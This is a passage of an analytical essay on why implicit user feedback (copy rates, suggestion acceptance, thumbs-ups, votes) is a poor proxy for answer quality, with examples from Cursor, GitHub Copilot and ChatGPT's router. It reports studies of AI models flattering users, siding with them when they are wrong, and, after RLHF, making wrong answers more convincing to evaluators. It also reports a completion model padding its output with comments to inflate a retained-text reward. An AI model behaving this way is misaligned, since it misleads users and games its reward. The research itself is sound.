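Users have to move code, emails and translations somewhere else to use them, but they only need to read and understand an explanation. Suppose 80% of users like the answers to each kind of request, and only satisfied users copy them. If 60% of those users copy code and 5% copy explanations, the copy rates are 48% and 4%, even though satisfaction is the same.

The absence of a copy also means different things. If *q* is the share of users who like the response and *a* is the share of those users who copy it, then

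$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{q(1-a)}{1-qa}$$

For code, this gives a 62% chance that an uncopied answer pleased its user, so the absence of a copy noticeably lowers that chance. For explanations it gives 79%, almost the same as the 80% the operator would have assumed without looking at the log. A router that treats every uncopied explanation as a failure therefore learns almost nothing from the missing copies.

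Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, which uses the text of the request and response to estimate *q* and *a* separately. As with thumbs-ups, the log alone can't separate the two. A 4% copy rate could mean that 80% of users liked the answer and 5% of those copied it, or that 8% liked it and 50% of those copied it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these probabilities are correct. The experiments used copies simulated from three datasets of explicit ratings, so they don't show how well the method would work on a real product's log.

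When people read an answer without copying it, an operator could look at how they read it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 59 crowd workers asked questions about topics they had chosen. A website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. When workers saw two answers side by side, reward models that used only the text picked the worker's preferred answer about 55% of the time. Adding reading behaviour raised this to 64%. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through a long answer to finish it.

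That is a modest improvement over guessing, and the true figure is probably lower, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Like copying, reading behaviour indicates only what people liked.

### More code blocks, more copies

An operator can raise the copy rate through formatting alone. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 users take some text from the answer with either of two prompts. With prompt A, the model puts that text in a code block, which has a Copy button, in 30% of answers. Prompt B adds the instruction "put anything the user might reuse in a code block", which raises the share to 90%. Three quarters of the users who want the text press the button when there is one, and everyone else copies by hand. The product, like Copilot, logs only button presses, so the recorded copy rate is 9%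 with prompt A and 27% with prompt B, although the same number of users take text.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who take text | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, users who see a code block | 120 | 360 |
| Logged copies | 90 | 270 |
| Copy rate | 9% | 27% |

The copy rate triples, although the answers contain the same information and the same number of people use them. An A/B test would need only about 70 responses per prompt to detect this difference with 80% power, so a bandit choosing between the prompts would quickly settle on B.

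Also logging keyboard copies would remove this difference, since both prompts would then have a copy rate of 40%. Formatting could still affect the rate if a visible button encouraged people to copy text they would otherwise have just read.

### Copying compared with results

No public study appears to compare whether users copied individual answers with independent grades of those answers. So operators that optimise the copy rate have no published evidence on how closely it follows answer quality, though some may have measured this privately.

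The nearest public evidence comes from Mozannar and colleagues, who compared copying and accepting with how quickly people finished programming tasks. Their 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, some had a model that suggested code as they typed, and some had a chat window. Across all the chat models, participants copied code from 35.8% of responses. These are the results for the three models that the researchers tested in both forms:

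| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat responses copied | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 78 seconds shorter |

An operator choosing between the two CodeLlama models by either of the first two measures would have picked the smaller one, whose users were slower than people with no AI. In the chat version, people with the larger model finished tasks about 23% faster than those with the smaller one.

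The larger model took about ten seconds to respond in chat, twice as long as the others, and over half of the comments on its code suggestions were complaints that it ignored the context. Participants also rated it the least helpful of the three. Copying and accepting therefore matched participants' opinions of the models better than they matched how fast participants worked.

This suggests that the copy rate ranks models wrongly, but the study is too small to prove it. Each group had around 25 to 35 people, and the differences in copying and accepting between the two CodeLlama models could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 came first on all three measures. The models are also old, and nobody checked whether each copied response was correct.

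### Cursor Tab's reward

The best public account of a company optimising for acceptance comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts the developer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the developer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Unwanted suggestions interrupt people, so the model must also learn when to suggest nothing.

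In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The right-hand side also gives a simpler way to read the reward, which is that every acceptance earns 1 and every suggestion costs 0.25 to show. It has the same form as the router's reward of signal minus cost, with interruption as the cost. More generally, a reward of *A* for acceptance and a penalty of *B* for rejection set the threshold at

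$$\frac{B}{A+B}$$

Suppose that in 1,000 situations, the model has 400 possible suggestions with a 60% chance of acceptance, 300 with a 30% chance and 300 with a 10% chance. The model's choice of threshold has these effects:

| Suggestions shown | Number shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 360 | 36% | 110 |
| Chance above 25% | 700 | 330 | 47% | 155 |
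| Chance above 50% | 400 | 240 | 60% | 140 |

The reward is highest somewhere between showing every suggestion, which would maximise the number of acceptances, and showing only the safest ones, which would maximise the acceptance rate. The best point depends on how Cursor weighs an acceptance against an interruption. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

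Cursor trains Tab by deploying a version, recording which suggestions developers accept, and making higher-reward choices more likely. This method needs data from the current version, so each step takes 1.5 to 2 hours of deployment and data collection. As with a router, the log doesn't record what developers would have done with suggestions the model withheld.

A rejection also needs a definition. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of a similar system. The program records a rejection if the developer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A developer who reads a long suggestion for 11 seconds and then accepts it would be recorded as rejecting it.

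### Better suggestions or fewer attempts

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two changes gives

$$0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$$

With the same number of requests, developers therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions in total.

Filtering alone could explain nearly all of the rise in the acceptance rate. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300. A perfect filter that removed 210 of the rejected suggestions would leave 300 acceptances out of 790, raising the rate by 27% without changing any of the suggested code. Cursor's figures correspond to 303 out of 790. Any real filter would also remove some suggestions that developers would have accepted, so the new model probably wrote some better suggestions too, but the published percentages aren't enough to work out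 how many.

Fewer interruptions are still a benefit. In the example, rejected suggestions fall by 30%, from 700 to 487. To find out whether the code itself had improved, an operator could take a random sample of situations, have both models produce a suggestion in each, always show one of the two at random, and compare the acceptance rates. This would briefly bring back the unwanted suggestions that the training had removed.

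### Text that stays in the code

Short suggestions can also raise the acceptance rate. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub first optimised Copilot for acceptance, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Yet in its guide for customers, GitHub still interprets a rising acceptance rate as a sign of "increasing trust and usefulness".

GitHub now also measures *accepted and retained characters*, the text that developers accept and leave in their code. Suppose one model suggests five-character endings to lines, and developers accept 60% of them and keep all of the text. Another suggests 200-character functions, and developers accept 25% of them and keep half of the text. For every 100 suggestions, the first model contributes 300 retained characters and the second contributes 2,500, even though the first has the higher acceptance rate. Neither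 measure includes the time developers spend checking the longer code.

GitHub reports that its new custom model had 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are per suggestion shown, the average accepted suggestion left about 7% more text in the code, since 1.20 / 1.12 ≈ 1.07. The new model also cut waiting time by 35%. Developers in *Copilot Arena* accepted fewer completions when they had to wait longer, so the shorter wait may explain some of the rise in acceptance.

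Rewarding a model for the number of characters users keep encourages it to write more. GitHub found that an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so it added a penalty for unnecessary comments. The company doesn't say which part of the reward caused this, but harmless comments that developers left in place would increase the count of retained characters.

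Evidence is mixed on whether survival is a better measure than acceptance. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with their logs. The acceptance rate correlated at 0.24 with how productive the developers felt, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in felt productivity. The share of accepted suggestions that survived had a weaker correlation, whether the team checked after 30 seconds or ten minutes.

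Mozannar and colleagues, however, found that accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Survival matched the time people saved, but acceptance rates did not. The two findings are compatible because the Copilot study compared how individual developers felt, whereas Mozannar and colleagues compared models by how quickly people worked. An operator choosing a model needs the second kind of comparison, but Mozannar and colleagues covered only three models and tracked the code for only a minute.

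It also matters whether survival is measured per suggestion accepted or per suggestion shown. Developers accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-7b almost twice as often as those from CodeLlama-34b, so the smaller model would have left more surviving suggestions for every 100 shown unless the larger model's accepted suggestions survived almost twice as often.

Whether a suggestion counts as surviving depends on how a change is defined. If the program requires an exact match, a useful suggestion is recorded as a failure when the developer renames one variable. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also counted suggestions as "mostly unchanged" if the edits came to less than 33%. But if a developer corrects a 40-character line by changing "<" to "<=", the edit is one character, or 2.5%, so the suggestion counts as mostly unchanged even though it was wrong.

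Waiting longer to check whether code was kept gives developers more time to find mistakes, but they may also change it for unrelated reasons, such as a new requirement. Other code survives because nobody has looked at it again.

### Tests and the cost of waiting

Before releasing a model, GitHub inserts the model's suggestions into software projects with thorough tests and measures how often the projects build and pass. These results reflect answer quality much more closely than acceptance does, at least for code that the tests cover. They provide little evidence of whether a suggestion was useful to the person typing, so GitHub also uses a language model as a judge, asks developers for their opinions and runs A/B tests.

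An operator could instead record tests that users run on their own code. These results would be closer to real use but much rarer, since many users don't write tests or share the results. A failure might also come from code that the developer wrote. The following example uses invented success rates, and shows how many suggestions each model in an A/B test would need for 80% power to detect a 10% rise in successes:

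| Success means | Successes per 1,000 suggestions | Suggestions needed per model | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer accepts the code | 300 | 3,800 | Developer has not run it |
| Code is unchanged after ten minutes | 240 | 5,100 | Nobody has checked it |
| Code is unchanged and passes a relevant test | 60 | 26,000 | The test misses the error |

A later measure can still require fewer suggestions if it separates the models more clearly. If the better model raised tested successes by 30% but acceptances by only 10%, the operator would need about 3,100 suggestions per model to detect the difference in tested successes and 3,800 to detect the difference in acceptances. But the operator would wait longer for the test results, and a router that learned only from them would adapt slowly.

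### When agents edit the code themselves

Acceptance rates don't work for coding agents, which change files directly instead of offering suggestions. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* includes a sample report in which an agent made 345 changes and added 2,342 lines, with zero acceptances. An operator that still used acceptance rates would conclude that the agent had failed every time.

Cursor measures a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed periods. It compares this rate in A/B tests of different versions of the software around the model. Changing requirements and colleagues' edits should affect both versions equally on average, so Cursor doesn't have to work out why each line disappeared.

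Models can also be compared by their cost per line of code added. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes Cursor's figures for this measure, which makes a cheap model look less attractive if developers often discard its code. In Cursor's data, more expensive models also have higher acceptance rates. But cost per line penalises concise code. If two models solve a problem at the same cost, one in 20 lines and the other in 80, the first looks four times as expensive.

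A still later sign of success is a merged pull request, a set of proposed changes that has become part of the shared code, usually after a colleague's review. In Cursor's data for June 2026, about a third of one-message conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four fifths of conversations with 12 or more messages from the user. Developers merged 67% of the pull requests from the short conversations and 59% of those from the long ones. The long conversations still produced more merged requests overall, at least 47 per 100 conversations compared with about 22 for the short ones.

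An operator that looked only at the share of requests merged would therefore prefer the short conversations, which is the same mistake as judging Tab by its acceptance rate alone. The higher total doesn't prove that longer conversations cause more merges either, because developers chose how long to continue and may have stopped early when they only wanted to ask a question.

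## Satisfied users and correct answers

If every user rated every answer immediately and honestly, the problems with rare clicks, position and timing would disappear. But the borrower who was given the answer $3,360 would still click thumbs-up, because they can't tell that it's wrong.

Even users who rate honestly consider several things at once, including whether the answer looks correct, whether they like its length, format and tone, how long they waited, and whether it agrees with what they already thought. A model can earn more approval on any of these without getting more answers right.

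### Errors that users don't notice

Let *q* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, *d* the share of wrong answers in which the user notices the error, and *a* the share of users who approve when they see nothing wrong. If nobody approves of an answer after noticing an error in it, the approval rate is

$$a\,\bigl(1 - d(1 - q)\bigr)$$

The term *d*(1 − *q*) is the share of answers with an error that the user notices. With *a* = 90%, three models would get these approval rates:

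| Errors that users notice | Model with 60% correct answers | Model with 95% | Model with 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 89.8% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| 80% | 61.2% | 86.4% | 88.6% |

Suppose one model answers correctly 95% of the time and another 60%, and users approve an answer unless they notice an error. If users notice one error in ten, the models' approval rates differ by only 3.5 percentage points. A friendlier tone that made users 4% more likely to approve the less accurate model's answers would put that model ahead. If users noticed 80% of errors, the tone would have to make them more than 41% more likely to approve.

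The last two columns show that as models improve, feedback becomes less useful for ranking them. In the first row, a boost of only 0.3% from its tone is enough for the 95% model to overtake the 98% model, compared with 2.5% in the last row.

The difference in accuracy between current models can be too small for most operators to detect from user ratings. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts. Compared with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer responses that contained a factual error, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer. Suppose, for illustration, that the older model made an error in 10% of its responses. Luna would then make one in 3.8% and Sol in 3.2%. If users noticed half of the errors, disapproved of those responses and approved of 90% of the rest, the approval rates would be 88.3% for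 Luna and 88.6% for Sol. An A/B test would need about 220,000 ratings per model to detect that difference with 80% power, which is more than most operators would ever collect.

How many errors people notice depends on the subject and on how closely they look. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with human-written ones. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, mostly because it was thorough and well written, and they overlooked its errors 39% of the time. The error rate comes from an early version of ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to today's models. The figure for overlooked errors may be more relevant today because it depends partly on the readers, although newer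 models' mistakes may also be harder to see.

People without training seem to be worse at judging answers in medicine. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants rated even the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'.

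The share of errors that users notice also differs between models, and feedback favors the model whose errors are harder to spot. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, but users notice 50% of one model's errors and 20% of the other's. If users approve 90% of the answers in which they notice no error, and none of the rest, the models' approval rates are 81% and 86.4%. A router that uses approval as its reward would choose the second model, even though its users are more likely to act on a wrong answer.

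Training on human feedback can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model convinced more people but did no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Unlike most chatbot users, these evaluators were trying to find errors. Meta's model for predicting hearts was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

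### Longer answers and irrelevant citations

Users who can't check a claim may look for signs that someone else has, such as a citation. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations relate to users' votes. Its public website showed users two answers from anonymous models with web search, placed left and right at random, and asked which they preferred. Between March and May 2025, the site collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models.

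The team added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model, the same kind of model that the dueling router uses. Each feature gets a coefficient, which is positive if answers with more of that feature tend to win:

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Win rate with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all requests | 0.33 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.16 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 55% |
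| Claims whose citation supports them | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims whose citation is irrelevant | 0.27 | 57% |

The last column converts each coefficient into the chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. A unit is one step on the normalised scale the team used to measure differences between answers, not one extra citation.

Irrelevant citations were correlated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, although users who read the cited pages should have objected. The simplest explanation is that many users saw that an answer had sources but didn't open them.

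The comparison has some weaknesses. A language model sorted the citations, and it covered only about 800 conversations. A claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true, so users who voted for such an answer may have chosen the correct one. The study also shows only a correlation, and models that add many links may also write better answers. An operator could test whether the links themselves attract votes by adding irrelevant ones to a random half of its answers and comparing the votes, but this would mislead some users.

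Some preferences of this kind are reasonable. Answers that cited Wikipedia lost slightly more often, and those that cited technical sites, blogs and social media won slightly more often. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found Wikipedia articles that were too broad for the question, or too old for a question about recent sports news. Users also cared less about length when they wanted a single fact.

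Routers and prompt tests face the same risk here as with code blocks and the copy rate. A prompt with an instruction to cite more pages could get more votes whether or not those pages support the text.

### Answers that take the user's side

Agreement with the user is a harder case because users aren't neutral judges of answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how people rate it.

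The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four such quarrels and read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other:

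| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), quality ratings were 9% higher for sycophantic answers both in the imagined quarrels with warm or neutral wording and in the live chat, where the gain was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

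An operator that ran the same comparison as an A/B test would see higher ratings and probably more return visits for the sycophantic version, and would release it. OpenAI made a similar mistake with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

Warm wording made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to reconcile. A model can therefore take the user's side in a dry, machine-like style, so an operator would not necessarily fix the problem by training the model to drop its compliments.

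The experiments measure correctness less directly than a benchmark does. A forum's verdict is a good sign of what most people think, but it doesn't establish who was right, and the participants' own quarrels had no verdict at all. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the model that supported them gave better advice. The experiments also recorded only participants' intention to return, and only after a single session. Someone who followed the advice and lost a friend might rate it differently six months later, after the operator's A/B test had ended.

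### Waiting for a better answer

Speed is part of the service, so it is reasonable for users to reward it. But this complicates comparisons between models, because those that answer hard questions best are often the slowest. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, for example, the larger CodeLlama model was slow and got poor ratings even though it saved its users time.

Suppose a fast model gets 80% of hard questions right and a slow one gets 92%. Users notice a third of the errors. One user in ten gives up before the slow model finishes.

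| | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who wait for the answer | 100% | 90% |
| Users who receive a correct answer | 80% | 83% |
| Users who receive an answer with no error that they notice | 93% | 88% |

The slow model gives more users a correct answer, but the fast one satisfies more users. This holds when between 4% and 13% of users give up waiting for the slow model, and choosing by satisfaction then selects the wrong model. Below 4%, the slow model is better on both measures. Above 13%, the fast model is better on both, because too many users leave before the slow model's answer arrives.

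An operator can separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the answer by adding a third group to its A/B test. This group gets the fast model's answers, delayed until the slow model would have finished. The difference in feedback between the two groups that get the fast model's answers shows the effect of the wait, and the difference between the delayed group and the slow model's group shows how much users prefer the slow model's answers. The delay annoys users without benefiting them, so the operator would want to keep that group small and the test short.

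### GPT-5's router and the users who left

The router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 is the best-known case in which speed and quality seem to have conflicted. It sent hard questions to a slower reasoning model and learned partly from when users switched models. A user who got tired of waiting and switched to the faster model produced the same signal whether or not the slower answer would have been better. Of the router's other signals, only measured correctness could count in favour of a slow, correct answer that users didn't recognise as correct. OpenAI's description of the router doesn't give the weight of each signal.

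The router increased the use of reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said usage rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder.

Four months later, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on the $5 Go plan. AI News' *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), a reprint of WIRED's report, cites one unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily active users. It doesn't give the size of the drop or a comparison with users who didn't have the router.

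OpenAI could have seen even a small effect. If the router gave slow answers to an additional 6% of free users one day, and one in ten of them stayed away the next day because of it, daily use would fall by 0.6%. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, that is millions of people.

One reading, which The Decoder shares, is that better answers scored lower on a measure of engagement because they were slower. The Decoder argues that people have learned to expect fast software and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise. It also points out that most users don't know that models differ in ability. On this reading, free users rarely chose reasoning models before the router because they didn't know when they needed one, and OpenAI removed the feature that had been choosing for them.

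Users may instead have been right to prefer speed. Chris Clark, the chief operating officer of OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, told WIRED that speed and tone tend to matter most in general chatbots, and that watching "thinking dots" for 20 seconds is "not very engaging". The fast model might also have correctly answered many of the questions that went to the reasoning model. With the success rates in the example above, sending 100 questions to the slow model turns 12 wrong answers into correct ones. If each question takes a minute longer, users wait a total of more than eight minutes for each additional correct answer. That wait is worthwhile for a tax return, but not for looking up an actor's name.

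The number of daily users isn't enough to choose between these readings, because it doesn't measure the harm from wrong answers. People may also have left for reasons other than the wait. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that users at the launch missed their favourite older models and felt that they had lost control, and that OpenAI said it had fixed "buggy routing". Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other.

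Cost is another motive. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was counting on free users not to notice which model they had. Both terms in the formula that subtracts cost from a signal favoured the fast model, so we can't tell from the removal which mattered more. OpenAI gave other reasons. It told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* say the change was meant "to maximize choice".

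The router stayed on for paying subscribers for another nine months. This fits the cost explanation, since subscribers pay for the slower answers, but it also fits the possibility that subscribers ask harder questions and are more willing to wait. It counts somewhat against the explanation that the router simply chose badly.

OpenAI also made the reasoning models themselves faster for subscribers. In the autumn of 2025 it let subscribers set how long GPT-5 would think, after feedback that it could take too long, according to BGR's *GPT-5's Thinking Speed Update Lets You Decide How Long ChatGPT Should Reason*. In January 2026 it shortened two of the settings because, in the words of the release notes, users "prefer faster responses", and in February it shortened the standard setting again. The company says it runs experiments to balance quality against speed. The notes don't include a measure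 of how much quality the shorter settings gave up, so subscribers can't tell whether the trade was worthwhile.

### How ChatGPT chooses a model now

OpenAI has since withdrawn most of the automatic switching. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that it ended for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026, except for safety. These are the arrangements in the autumn and early winter of 2026:

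| Plan | Who decides how much the model thinks |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | User presses a Think button for harder questions |
| Plus and Pro | User sets a level |
| Business | User sets a level, but ChatGPT can add reasoning to the Instant setting |
| Enterprise and Edu | User sets a level, except in workspaces with special routing for medical questions |

OpenAI's help page says that on the Plus and Pro plans, even asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the level. *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, also from OpenAI, says Business users can manage automatic reasoning with the Higher intelligence setting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says older models may still redirect requests about safety or personal finance.

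The new controls give a fast answer to people who want one, and they remove one source of bad data, since nobody who chose Instant has to wait for a reasoning model. But users must now decide how hard a question is before they see an answer. The borrower may well think that a loan calculation is easy, choose Instant and get $3,360. The user's choice shows how difficult they believe the question is, and an operator that treated it as a measure of actual difficulty would adopt the same misconception.

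OpenAI has also tried to make the wait easier for users. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to begin its answer while it is still reasoning and add to it later. This should mean fewer people give up, but it also makes feedback harder to interpret, because a user may click thumbs-up, copy the text or leave before the model has finished.

More accurate fast models may matter more than any of these changes. GPT-5.6 Luna, which free users get by default, made far fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's test. If the fast model is right nearly as often as the slow one, users who prefer speed give up little accuracy.

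### Where users judge well

Miroyan and colleagues argue for letting the person who wrote the question vote on the answers, because no expert knows what that person wanted. When three experts judged 100 of the answer pairs, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In some of the disagreements the user must have missed an error, and in others the expert must have misunderstood the request. The study doesn't show how many there were of each, so the 68% doesn't measure how often users are right.

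The same team found some evidence that users notice better content even when they can't see the sources. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in an ordinary chat setting and hid the citations. Users showed no clear preference overall, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without it and 245 ties. On factual lookups, however, they preferred the version with search, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The team says the answers from that version usually contained more precise dates, names and figures. Nobody checked whether these details were correct, but a model that can look facts up should get more of them right.

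Complaints are often more informative than praise, because a complaint usually means that the user has found a problem, while approval only requires not seeing one. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, and users notice half of all errors and also reject 10% of answers in which they see none, the formula from the beginning of this section gives an answer a 22% chance of being wrong after a thumbs-down and a 2.6% chance after a thumbs-up. An operator with a limited budget for expert review would therefore find more than four times as many errors by reading rejected answers as by reading random ones. The advantage shrinks when users are poor judges. If they notice only 10% of errors, the chance of an error after a thumbs-down is 9%.

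Evidence from real products at least partly supports this. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, complaints helped models fix problems they otherwise missed. Most of Trendyol's dissatisfied shoppers called the answer incomplete, and they could tell whether they still had a question even if they were mistaken about the product.

Approval should follow correctness most closely when people can test an answer before they rate it. A developer who runs a function sees whether it crashes, and someone who enters a spreadsheet formula sees whether the cell shows an error. These tests catch only some mistakes. A formula can return a believable number from the wrong column, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted wrong programs after testing them.

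The timing of a feedback request matters as much as the subject of the question. A traveller can't judge an answer about a museum's opening hours until they reach the door, and a borrower may not learn how much interest they will pay until the lender sends a repayment schedule. An operator that waited until then to ask would get fewer replies, but the people who replied would know whether the answer was right.

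## Why the option with the highest score is overrated

Tone, speed, position and unnoticed mistakes all give some serving options more approval than their answers deserve. An option is more likely to get the highest score if these factors inflate its score, so the top option is usually worse than its score suggests. The gap grows with the number of options compared.

### How much of a lead is real

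Suppose an operator compares several prompts by the share of users who say they are satisfied. Each prompt's score has three parts:

$$S = Q + B + N$$

*Q* is the score the prompt would get if users rewarded only answer quality. *B* is a lasting bias from everything else users reward, such as a warm manner. *N* is sampling noise, due to chance in which users gave a rating. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise but not the bias.

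Assume that the three parts are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, across the prompts. The best prediction of quality from the score is then a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Because *Q* is unrelated to *B* and *N*, its covariance with the score is simply its own variance, so the slope is

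$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

where each *σ* is a standard deviation, the typical size of the differences between prompts. On average, this is the share of a measured lead that is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same ratio for reward models. Animal breeders use a version of it to predict how much of the chosen parents' advantage will pass to their offspring.

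In the following example, quality and bias each have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and about 80% of users are satisfied:

| Ratings per prompt | Standard deviation of noise | Real share of a lead | Real part of a 6-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 17% | 1.0 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 33% | 2.0 points |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 44% | 2.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 50% | 3.0 points |

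Even with unlimited traffic, half of the top option's lead in score doesn't reflect better quality. Repeating the A/B test wouldn't reveal this, because users would reward the same warm manner again. The operator also can't tell from the scores alone how much of the variation comes from quality and how much from bias, so they need independent grades for a random sample of answers.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a bias that is equal for all options doesn't change their ranking. If every prompt gains five points because users are polite, the best one still comes first, so bias affects the ranking only when it differs between options.

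### The winner's curse

Economists call this effect the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for decisions in general. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example of three options that are all worth zero. Each option's estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

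The more candidates there are, the more the highest score tends to overstate quality. The highest-scoring of 10 equally good prompts scores about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, purely through luck or bias, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 2.5. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If those variants were equally good, the top score would be about two standard deviations above their average, so a company that can test that many and publish only the top score has a considerable advantage.

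If the prompts do differ in quality, a larger field also brings better winners. With 400 ratings per prompt and the same standard deviations as before, the averages are:

| Prompts compared | Winner's score above average | Winner's quality above average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 5.3 points | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 8.7 points | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |
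| 1,000 | 11.2 points | 3.7 points | 7.5 points |

Going from 10 prompts to 100 raises the winner's score by 3.4 points and its quality by 1.1.

An overrated winner may still be the right choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an analysis of A/B tests, notes that an experimenter's regret depends only on which option they choose, not on how well they estimated its value. In the table, the prompt with the highest score is still the best guess for which prompt is best.

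The overstatement matters when the winner costs more. Suppose a model leads by 6 points and costs 0.8 cents more per response. Over 1,000 requests, the operator seems to pay $8 for 60 more satisfied users, or 13 cents each. If only a third of the lead reflects better answers, the $8 pays for 20 more satisfied users, at 40 cents each.

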